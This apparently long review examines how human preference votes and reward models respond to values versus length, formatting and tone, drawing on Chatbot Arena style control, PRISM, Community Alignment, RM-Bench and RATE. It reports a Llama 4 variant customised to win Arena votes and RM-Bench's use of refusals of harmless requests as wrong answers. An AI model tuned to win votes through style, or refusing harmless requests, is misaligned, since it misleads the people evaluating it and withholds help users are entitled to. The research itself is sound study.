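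A common difference between responses does not necessarily affect votes. In Community Alignment, 14% of pairs differ in whether a response recommends minimalist, budget-friendly choices, but this has no measurable effect on which response wins. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tried to predict ratings from length, formatting, refusals and phrases where the model calls itself an AI. Several of these had clear effects, but together they explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

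Movva and colleagues say that the contrast between the datasets "likely" comes from the sampling, but the prompts probably contribute too. PRISM's participants received the values instruction for only two of their six conversations. They could talk about anything in two others and had to raise something controversial in the last two, which makes refusals more likely. Community Alignment includes preset prompts from which the researchers excluded politics, health and other sensitive subjects. Isolating the effect of the responses would require keeping the prompts the same.

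### How narrow ordinary responses are

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether ordinary sampling produces responses as varied as people's values. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and acceptance of social change. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy, diversity and environmental protection.

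The polling company YouGov recruited samples of 3,000 people, chosen to be nationally representative, in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and requests for travel tips, and each participant judged responses to 20 of them. Every prompt came with four responses. One was the model's default answer. The researchers picked the other three by hand so that two leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0. A participant's position on each dimension was the average of these scores.

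The researchers then collected 20 responses to each of the same prompts from each of 21 language models, a newer group than PRISM's 21. GPT-4o judged whether each response leaned toward one end or the other relative to the balanced response. Its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time.

In every country, people's scores spread across all four combinations of values. The English responses of all 21 models fell almost entirely in one combination, secular-rational with self-expression, and only 41% of people had scores within the models' range. When the researchers drew sets of four responses from one model, on average 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional response and 30% contained at least one survival response. Changing the temperature did not reliably raise these figures. Asking for diverse values raised them to 60% and 53%, so the models could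 write such responses but seldom did so unprompted. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

The evidence about the models is stronger than the evidence about people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues left out every choice of the default answer because it usually leaned toward self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave that end of the dimension two of the four options. But participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, and between 35% and 53% of the time in the other four countries. If the two dimensions had roughly equal numbers of prompts, an American's position on each was the average of about three choices, and such averages would vary widely even if everybody had the same values. Some of the spread between people is therefore chance, and the 41% figure probably overstates how badly the models match them.

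With the default answers included, participants' scores shifted toward self-expression, although many in every country remained on the survival side. The balance between traditional and secular-rational values held steady. The finding that four samples rarely include a traditional response doesn't depend on the participants' choices.

The five countries in the survey also looked surprisingly alike, given that Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain large differences between countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. So the values that divide people in a social survey may not divide them when they ask a chatbot for help with a wedding toast.

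### The same prompts with different responses

The best evidence that sampling limits what we can learn from votes comes from an experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and changed only the responses, comparing three sets: responses sampled from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses that one model wrote when asked for diverse values.

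The researchers used GPT-4o instead of human annotators to pick the response closest to a given value, for example the most traditional one. They trained a model on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the model's responses before and after training. A win rate of 50% means the model learned nothing about the value. The table gives the results for the smaller of two Llama models, which they trained first to imitate the chosen responses and then to prefer them to the rejected ones.

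| Value favoured by the votes | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, the diverse responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases. Using 21 models instead of one helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but far less than asking one model for varied responses did.

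The simulated annotator had a clear goal and applied it to every pair, so inconsistent human tastes cannot explain the poor results in the first two columns. The responses were often too similar in their values. When the judge saw no difference, the researchers broke the tie at random, so the vote carried no information about values. The model had trouble learning even secular-rational preferences, which most models' answers already fit, because the judge had few traditional responses to reject.

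The judge matched the researchers' own labels 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Its errors do little to undermine the comparison, because the same judge chose the responses and tested the trained models. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers only two dimensions. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their evidence for the benefits of diverse sampling weaker than their evidence for the failure of ordinary sampling. The experiment also doesn't show how much real annotators disagree on these dimensions, but it shows that a dataset like PRISM could miss such a disagreement even if it were large.

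*PEARL* (2026) describes a personalisation method that updates a model of a user when some of the user's preferences change. The researchers divided users into three groups of about 450 by the variety of the responses they saw, measured as the distance between the responses' embeddings. The method beat a simpler one by 2.3 points for users who saw the most varied responses and by 1.0 point for those who saw the least varied. But distance between embeddings can reflect wording and tone as well as values, so we can't tell from this result which kind of variety helped.

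### When forced variety goes off topic

Many prompts have little to do with values, but a model asked for diverse values may bring them in anyway. In Community Alignment, one user wanted ideas for stylish outfits for a formal event. One response suggested a classic black tuxedo, while another put sustainability first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. A beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy.

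With length held constant, Movva and colleagues estimate that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, they attribute this to sustainability being irrelevant to the prompts. They think hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, since 75% of annotators identify as centrist or left-leaning. Politics alone is weak evidence, because many centrists have no strong feelings about sustainability, but the examples make their explanation convincing. When sustainability was relevant, at least one annotator approved of it, praising a response about a restaurant in Barcelona for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients. A direct test would compare prompts for which sustainability matters with prompts for which it doesn't.

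The same problem affects other features that seem to measure values. Offering cultural or spiritual reflections lowered the win rate by 25 points, but the feature's full description adds "rather than concrete practical details". A devout annotator who wants a packing list may reject a spiritual reflection simply because it doesn't include one. Giving practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or philosophical critique raised the win rate by 36 points. Annotators who seem to vote against a value in such pairs may be choosing the more useful answer.

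This also matters for training. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability in general, even on prompts where users want to hear about it. The survey was partly protected against this because Zhang, Milli and colleagues selected its responses by hand, looking for sets in which all the options seemed equally plausible. Selecting by hand is feasible for 60 prompts but much harder for a dataset with more than 200,000 comparisons.

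Irrelevance explains the low average better than it explains the differences between annotators. Sustainability has an average slope of −0.28 with a spread of 0.22, so if slopes follow a bell curve, as Movva and colleagues assume, about 10% of annotators would favour the more sustainable response. The slopes also vary with political orientation, which would be odd if the feature measured only irrelevance. Some of the spread may still come from differences in how much people mind a digression, because the votes don't show whether an annotator dislikes environmentalism or dislikes being lectured about it when shopping for a suit.

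## How much length, formatting and tone sway the average vote

The best evidence on how much style affects the average vote comes from leaderboards, because their operators want to remove its effect. In the summer of 2024, the Chatbot Arena rankings looked odd to some users because GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was near the top, while the Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. One possible reason was that annotators were rewarding long, neatly formatted answers. In August, *Does style matter?*, a post by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, introduced style control, which ranks models with length and formatting held constant.

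### How style control works

An ordinary leaderboard gives each model a score β and converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z's are the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS measures length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each γ is the weight that the average annotator puts on one of these differences. The fitting procedure chooses the β's and γ's together to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the same model tends to win more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the γ for length will be positive. Each β estimates how strong a model would be against opponents whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

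The result depends on how the differences are measured. LMSYS divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum, (a − b)/(a + b), because 20 extra tokens matter more to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, an earlier correction for a benchmark with automatic judges, uses tanh((a − b)/s), where s is the standard deviation of the difference across all pairs and tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. The table compares the two formulas, assuming s is 200 tokens.

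| Lengths of the two answers | Arena's formula | AlpacaEval's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 tokens | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 40 and 20 tokens | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 and 500 tokens | 0.33 | 0.99 |

When only one of the two answers has headers, Arena's formula gives a value of 1 whether that answer has one header or twenty. The same is true of lists and bold text.

LMSYS then normalises each feature but doesn't say how. Normalising usually means rescaling a feature to a standard deviation of 1, and the win probabilities below are based on that scale. They apply to two equally strong models whose answers differ by one standard deviation on one feature.

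| Difference in | Coefficient, all four features included | Chance of winning | Coefficient, length only | Coefficient, formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 0.267 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | – | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | – | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | – | 0.056 |

Length clearly influences votes but is far from deciding them. An answer two standard deviations longer than its rival wins only 62% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features wins 58%.

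The formatting coefficients add up to 0.211 when LMSYS leaves length out but only 0.074 when it includes length, because formatted answers tend to be long. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor.

### Why small effects change ranks so much

Controlling for style barely changed the top of the leaderboard but moved some models many places. The table shows overall ranks, except in the last column, which shows ranks on a set of harder prompts.

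| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (27 August version) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
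| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell much more clearly.

Grok-2-mini could fall twelve places because the models' scores were so close together. Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a coefficient of 0.249 is worth 43 points. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the post that released the code behind the leaderboards, includes an example ranking, based on votes published in July 2025, in which only 63 points separate first place from tenth. A model whose answers were consistently one standard deviation longer than its rivals' could close most of that gap through length alone. So a large change in rank doesn't mean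 that style decides most votes.

### Tone and emojis

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labeled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It was told to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the topic was.

| Feature | Coefficient, all features included | Coefficient, only emojis and tone |
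|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

The effect of length had barely changed in eight months. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Positive tone helped, but its coefficients shrank by a third or more when the regression also included length and formatting, which suggests that cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

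Chen and colleagues also counted how often answers with one tone beat answers with another. Each row gives the win rate of the tone on the left.

| | vs very negative | vs negative | vs neutral | vs positive | vs very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
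| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

A win rate of 78% seems inconsistent with coefficients of a few hundredths. One reason for the gap is that the win rates are raw counts, not adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers. If stronger models also sound more cheerful, some of the wins attributed to tone come from the models' strength. Scaling probably matters too. If the tone features have a standard deviation of 1, like the others, and few answers are negative, then a negative tone shifts its feature by several standard deviations. A small coefficient can then mean a large effect in the few battles where that tone appears.

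Very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where a chatbot that joins in does better than one that avoids the request. Annotators who pick the ruder answer to such a prompt are rewarding the chatbot for following the request, so their votes are weak evidence of a general taste for rudeness.

Controlling for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. LMArena said that month that Meta should have made clear that the Llama version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's fall in rank suggests that its style and tone accounted for some of its appeal.

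In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) uses Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what users value in a chatbot. He finds that people on average prefer a positive tone to a neutral one and strongly dislike negative or tentative answers. The effects of style depend on the prompt. Complex language helps an answer about mathematics or code but hurts most answers that give practical guidance. Bold text, tables and lists help most when people want information or practical guidance.

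Caoui also estimates how much the benefit to users grew between July 2024 and July 2025, and why. More intelligent models account for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% in coding. In practical guidance, improvements in features such as tone, readability and formatting account for 44% to 47%. So how much people value style depends heavily on what they are asking for.

### Arena's method in 2026

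Arena still adjusts for style by adding extra features to the Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception. In August 2025, Arena returned the leaderboard for models that search the web to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because it had noticed that style affects votes differently on that leaderboard and wanted to study how.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct two biases that have little to do with how an answer is written. The site had begun turning some ordinary one-model chats into blind battles, where annotators favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a feature for each bias. Arena doesn't explain why annotators favoured models from the same company, but it could be partly because users had grown used to a particular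 style.

Neither document gives new coefficients for length, formatting or tone, so the April 2025 figures may be a poor guide to votes on today's models, especially since chatbots' styles keep changing. Caoui finds, for instance, that OpenAI's answers have become easier to read while Anthropic's have become more complex. Outside researchers could estimate new coefficients from the votes that Arena releases, because the ranking code is public.

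### SEAL Showdown

In *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the data company Scale AI describes its rival leaderboard. People use Scale AI's chat application for their own purposes, and it occasionally offers them a blind comparison between the model they are using and another. Most prompts are conversational, and only 12% involve coding.

Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties. Excluding those, the longer answer won about 77% of the time. This is far more than Arena's 56%, but 2,000 tokens is perhaps 1,500 words, and these raw win rates aren't adjusted for which model wrote the longer answer.

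Scale AI controls for style by adding the differences in token count, number of formatting elements and loading time to its regression. It reports that annotators favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers, but it gives the effects as changes in rank and score instead of coefficients. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often answered without Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. With all three controls, o3 was ninth again.

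Annotators also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but says a factor missing from the regression could also explain the result. The second explanation seems more likely, since few people enjoy waiting. Caoui's estimates support it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are popular on average, but people like them less than other models with equal benchmark scores, which he attributes to their slowness. People may therefore seem to prefer slow answers only because slower models often give better ones, and the same could be true of long answers.

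### Formatting with length held constant

LMSYS found that formatting had a minor influence, but Movva and colleagues find a large one in the same arena. They estimate that Markdown formatting raises an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points when length is held constant. This is the largest positive effect among their Arena features, and 45% of pairs differ in Markdown formatting.

The results differ partly because they measure different things. The 19 points are the gap in answer A's chance of winning between pairs where A is more formatted and pairs where B is. If the answers are otherwise evenly matched, that chance rises from about 40% to 60%, so being more formatted raises an answer's chance about 10 points above even. Each LMSYS coefficient describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in a single kind of formatting.

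The two regressions also hold different things constant. LMSYS gives every model its own score, so if strong models use more formatting, their strength doesn't count as an effect of formatting. Movva and colleagues don't include the models' identities, so their estimate could include some of that strength. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, and layout may matter more when there is no right answer. They caution that their features may not cause the preferences they predict. The 19 points are best read as a description of which answers win on Arena, and probably overstate the effect of adding headings and lists to an existing answer.

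### Preferences that change from one dataset to another

Length matters much less in Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted 50.8% of 66,540 held-out votes from that dataset and character count predicted 49.6%, with 50% expected by chance. The votes were not random, because the direction the researchers fitted to all the annotators together predicted about 68% of held-out votes.

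The difference from Arena is smaller than it looks, because length by itself is a weak predictor there too. If length differences on Arena follow a bell curve, the average gap is 0.8 standard deviations. With a coefficient of 0.249, always picking the longer answer would then match the vote about 55% of the time between equally strong models.

It is also unclear whether Community Alignment's annotators care less about length or saw responses that differed less in length. One model wrote all the responses, mostly in sets, so their lengths may have been similar. The word-count test gives a pair that differs by three words the same weight as one that differs by three hundred, and a fairer test would use only pairs with a large difference. Still, Community Alignment's shared direction must measure something besides length, because length alone could not reach 68%.

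Length predicts almost nothing in Community Alignment, but the dataset still shows a strong average preference about style. Movva and colleagues estimate that, with length held constant, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate there by 48 points, a larger effect than they find for Markdown on Arena.

The effect of tone changes direction between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model judge the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Arena's annotators strongly prefer an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis. PRISM's annotators dislike that tone, and their dislike is the largest of all the effects compared. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Arena and Reddit but lower it in HH-RLHF.

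The setting probably explains much of this. Arena's visitors can ask for anything, including entertainment, while many of PRISM's participants were discussing abortion or religion, where a joke may seem out of place. The two groups also consist of different people, so the comparison can't show how one person's taste in tone would change with the subject. Either way, a tone coefficient from Arena doesn't apply to people in general.

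### Longer answers may be better answers

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is "still observational" and doesn't account for a possible "positive correlation between length and substantive quality". Its example is a reasoning question. An answer that explains each step is longer than one that gives only the result, and it may also be more likely to be correct and easier to check. An annotator who prefers the longer answer for those reasons still raises the coefficient for length.

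Giving each model its own score, β, solves only part of this problem. The score can account for one model being better than another in general, but the quality of a model's answers also varies. If its better answers are also longer, the coefficient for length includes some of the value of the extra content.

This also affects the corrected leaderboard. Two models might be equally accurate, but only one explains its answers. If annotators like the explanations, longer answers would win more often and the regression would give length a positive weight. Style control would then lower the explaining model's score, even though its explanations were useful. The correction can also do too little, because counting headers and tokens doesn't detect confident phrasing or flattery. A style-controlled score adjusts only for a few countable features, so it isn't a measure of substance.

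Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could show half the annotators an answer with headings and lists and the other half the same words as plain text, so any difference in votes would come from layout. Length is harder to isolate because adding words usually adds content, but a model could pad an answer with repetition or cut repetition out. In 2024 LMSYS said it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Eight months later, Chen and colleagues described their own analysis as observational and warned that tone, too, might be linked to the quality of an answer.

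### The same average can hide different tastes

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only an average effect unless it also compared annotators. Arena's regression fits a single length weight for all voters, and very different populations could produce a weight of about 0.25.

| Population | Chance that each annotator picks the longer answer | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a weight of 0.25 | 56% | 56% |
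| Half have a weight of 0.75, half have −0.25 | 68% or 44% | 56% |

Length is not one of the axes that separate people in the first population, but it could be one of the main ones in the second. In Community Alignment, word count predicts almost nothing, which could also be because opposite tastes for length cancel out.

The leaderboards have too little data on each person to settle this directly. Arena had only a few votes per user in early 2024, and about 60% of SEAL Showdown's participants made three comparisons or fewer. Caoui estimates how tastes vary on Arena and concludes that users differ mainly over style, including readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. With so few votes per person, such estimates rely heavily on the model's assumptions about how tastes are distributed and how they depend on the prompt. Someone who asks for a short Python script and someone who asks for a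 detailed travel plan may want answers of different lengths because their tasks differ, and might agree completely if they had the same prompt.

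## What reward models respond to, and how their directions get names

Experiments on annotators are slow, but a trained reward model can score any text in a fraction of a second. Researchers can therefore use reward models to run the kind of experiment that LMSYS wanted to run on voters, changing the style of an answer while keeping its content the same. The results are only indirect evidence about people, because a reward model can learn biases that no annotator has. They are still relevant to the axes, because Luo and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both looked for their directions inside reward models. Such a direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers have to work out what it measures before they can call it style or values.

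### Correct answers against elaborate ones

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style can outweigh substance in nearly 40 reward models. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a good answer and a bad one. In chat, the bad answer contains a planted factual error. In mathematics and code it is incorrect, and in safety it either refuses a harmless request or complies with a dangerous one. GPT-4o wrote most of the good and bad answers, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising which answer came from a stronger model.

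Each answer comes in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. The reward model compares every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Bad answer, short | Bad answer, detailed | Bad answer, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good answer, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Good answer, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
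| **Good answer, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that responded only to substance would do equally well in all nine cells. The table below gives the results for five of the models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
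| OffsetBias-RM | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the bad answer had the more elaborate style. We would expect accuracy near 50% if elaborate style raised the model's reward score about as much as being right did. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern and seems to favour plain answers, so a preference for elaborate ones is common in reward models but not universal.

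Correctness often raised a response's score very little, because the errors were subtle. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect sentence's score to 4.66. The Skywork model's hard accuracy was only 28% in mathematics and 31% in code, where it may have been unable to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In safety, where good and bad answers differ much more, it chose correctly in 96% of all comparisons. Style seems to decide the outcome mainly when the model detects little difference in content.

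Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that many reward models are "more akin to style preference models", because the styles they compare also differ in content. Good chat answers average 40 tokens in the short version and 351 in the detailed version, so the detailed version says a good deal more. Bad chat answers are also about 16% longer than good ones within each of the two detailed styles, so even some of the normal comparisons are slightly unfair.

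The benchmark also tests style against correctness, not against values. More than half of the prompts are mathematics or code, and *RM-R1* (2025) describes it as the most reasoning-intensive of three benchmarks for reward models. A model that scores a wrong answer above a correct one because of its Markdown formatting might still distinguish religious from secular advice well. The scores date from October 2024 and may not apply to current reward models, though researchers still use the benchmark, as in *AdaJudge* (2026).

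### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a property such as length affects a reward model's scores by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only that property. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers instead would be misleading if the long answers also happened to be better.

GPT-4o doesn't follow this instruction perfectly. It tends to correct typing errors, for instance, whatever it was supposed to change. Reber and colleagues deal with this by asking for a second rewrite that reverses the first. If the original answer is long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the result. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original:

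effect of length = score(lengthened again) − score(shortened)

Both texts have been through GPT-4o, so corrections that it makes in either direction cancel out.

The researchers tested the method on a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimates from simpler methods moved further from zero as errors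 increased.

For leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates than double rewriting of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates of the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the simpler method.

This seems to contradict RM-Bench, which tested some of the same models. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX trained to be less biased, and its hard accuracy on RM-Bench is seven points higher than FsfairX's. But Reber and colleagues find that it improved less on length than simple averages suggest, and that the training may have taught it to penalise complex answers.

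The results are compatible if reward models mostly respond to things that tend to come with length. A detailed answer in RM-Bench adds explanation as well as words, while a rewrite that changes only the length should add few new ideas. LMSYS suggested that human voters may likewise choose long answers because they explain more.

Double rewriting assumes that GPT-4o makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. This assumption is weaker for length, because lengthening a text tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove some. The estimates for length may therefore still include some effect of content. The assumption is safer for a property like tone, which a writer can change without adding or removing much content.

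### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

RM-Bench and RATE can test only the properties that the researchers thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a more open-ended test in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabularies, and Gemma-based ones have about 256,000.

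Many of the results seem to reflect values. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

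Other results have more to do with form. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in several models this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. When they searched for the highest-scoring answers of several tokens, asterisks, which mark bold text in Markdown, kept appearing. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at about 4.6 and "\*\* LOVE \*\*" at 9.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means the version with asterisks would be preferred about 99% of the time. Both the idea of love and the bold type raise the score, which a list of top-scoring words would not show.

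Some of the patterns probably reflect neither style nor anybody's values. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings of over 7,000 things with a ranking from a website where more than 12,000 people had voted on which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models'. The researchers suspect that terms for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected examples that teach reward models to avoid harm, so the models give the terms themselves low scores, even in harmless contexts. Overall, the models agreed with one another (average rank correlation 0.55) much more than with the human ranking (0.29). The website's users aren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, so some disagreement with them is expected.

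#### Values that come from before the votes

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used a psychologists' list of *agency* words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and *communion* words, which concern relationships (such as "friends" and "love"). They used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest or best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for a Llama-based model. For the worst thing, Llama-based models ranked communion words higher and Gemma-based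 models ranked agency words higher.

This difference was already present in the Llama and Gemma language models before anyone turned them into reward models, so annotators' votes don't explain it. The researchers also trained their own reward models from both, using the same votes and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training but never closed. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. In another developer's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

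An axis inside a reward model may therefore concern values without describing the values of the people who voted. This could affect Eldagla and colleagues' results, because their embeddings come from a Llama-based Skywork model that was one of the ten models in both token studies. Christian and colleagues remark that preference training handles style, tone and harmful content well but leaves inherited value biases in place. Their experiments support the claim about value biases, but they didn't measure how well the training changed style or tone.

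The 2026 study also contains a good example of an axis that resists a name. The researchers wanted to know which words best distinguish Llama from Gemma as answers to the original question. They gave each token the score

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that a small Gemma model gives the token and q is the probability that a small Llama model gives it. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever use. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" came first with 0.50. "Love" came second to last with −0.39, and last of all, with −0.51, was the pair of asterisks that starts bold text. Someone who looked only at the words would call this an axis of individualism against relationships, but the most extreme token at one end is a formatting mark.

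### Names from benchmark scores

Luo and colleagues named their PCA directions, which they call heads, by testing the first 100 on benchmark categories such as humour and noting which head did best on each. With the smaller of their two base models, head 9 scored the more humorous response higher 96.4% of the time. A single direction trained on the votes in the usual way did so 69.0% of the time.

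Chance can't explain a score like that. The humour category has more than 80 pairs, and if 100 heads chose at random, the best would get about 65%, even if each were scored in whichever direction gave the higher result. Head 9 clearly responds to some difference between the two sides of these pairs, but the humorous responses may also be more informal, more enthusiastic or longer, so a head that measured informality could get the same score.

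The other results give some reason to suspect this. Head 9 also tied for first place on user-friendliness, and head 12 came first on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. When Luo and colleagues worked out the best mixture of heads for each category, the storytelling mixture correlated at about 0.87 with the humour and creativity mixtures. The categories overlap so much that a head's name depends partly on which ones the benchmark includes. If it had a category for informality, head 9 might have come first there as well.

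A mixture of 100 random directions, weighted using five examples, reached 91% on humour, compared with 97.5% for a mixture of PCA heads, so humour isn't confined to a few special heads. That result wouldn't justify calling the random directions humour heads. With the larger base model, heads 7 and 37 did best on humour, and head 37 was also best on linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't manually check which preference each head corresponds to. Their scores show which heads are useful for which categories, but a head can help pick out jokes without measuring humour.

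### Names from a language model

Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to name their PReF axes. They scored a set of responses along each axis and asked GPT-4 what property best separated the highest-scoring responses from the lowest-scoring ones. A second prompt shortened the answer to a phrase with two opposite ends, such as "Informal vs. Formal" or "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

These axes are about style, but so were almost all of the simulated users' preferences. GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two preferences drawn from a list of seven attributes.

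| Class | What the simulated users could disagree about |
|---|---|
| Surface style | Whether answers should be long or short |
| Manner | How formal, funny, courteous, eager and engaging answers should be |
| Stance | Whether answers should sound sure of themselves |
| Substantive values | Nothing |

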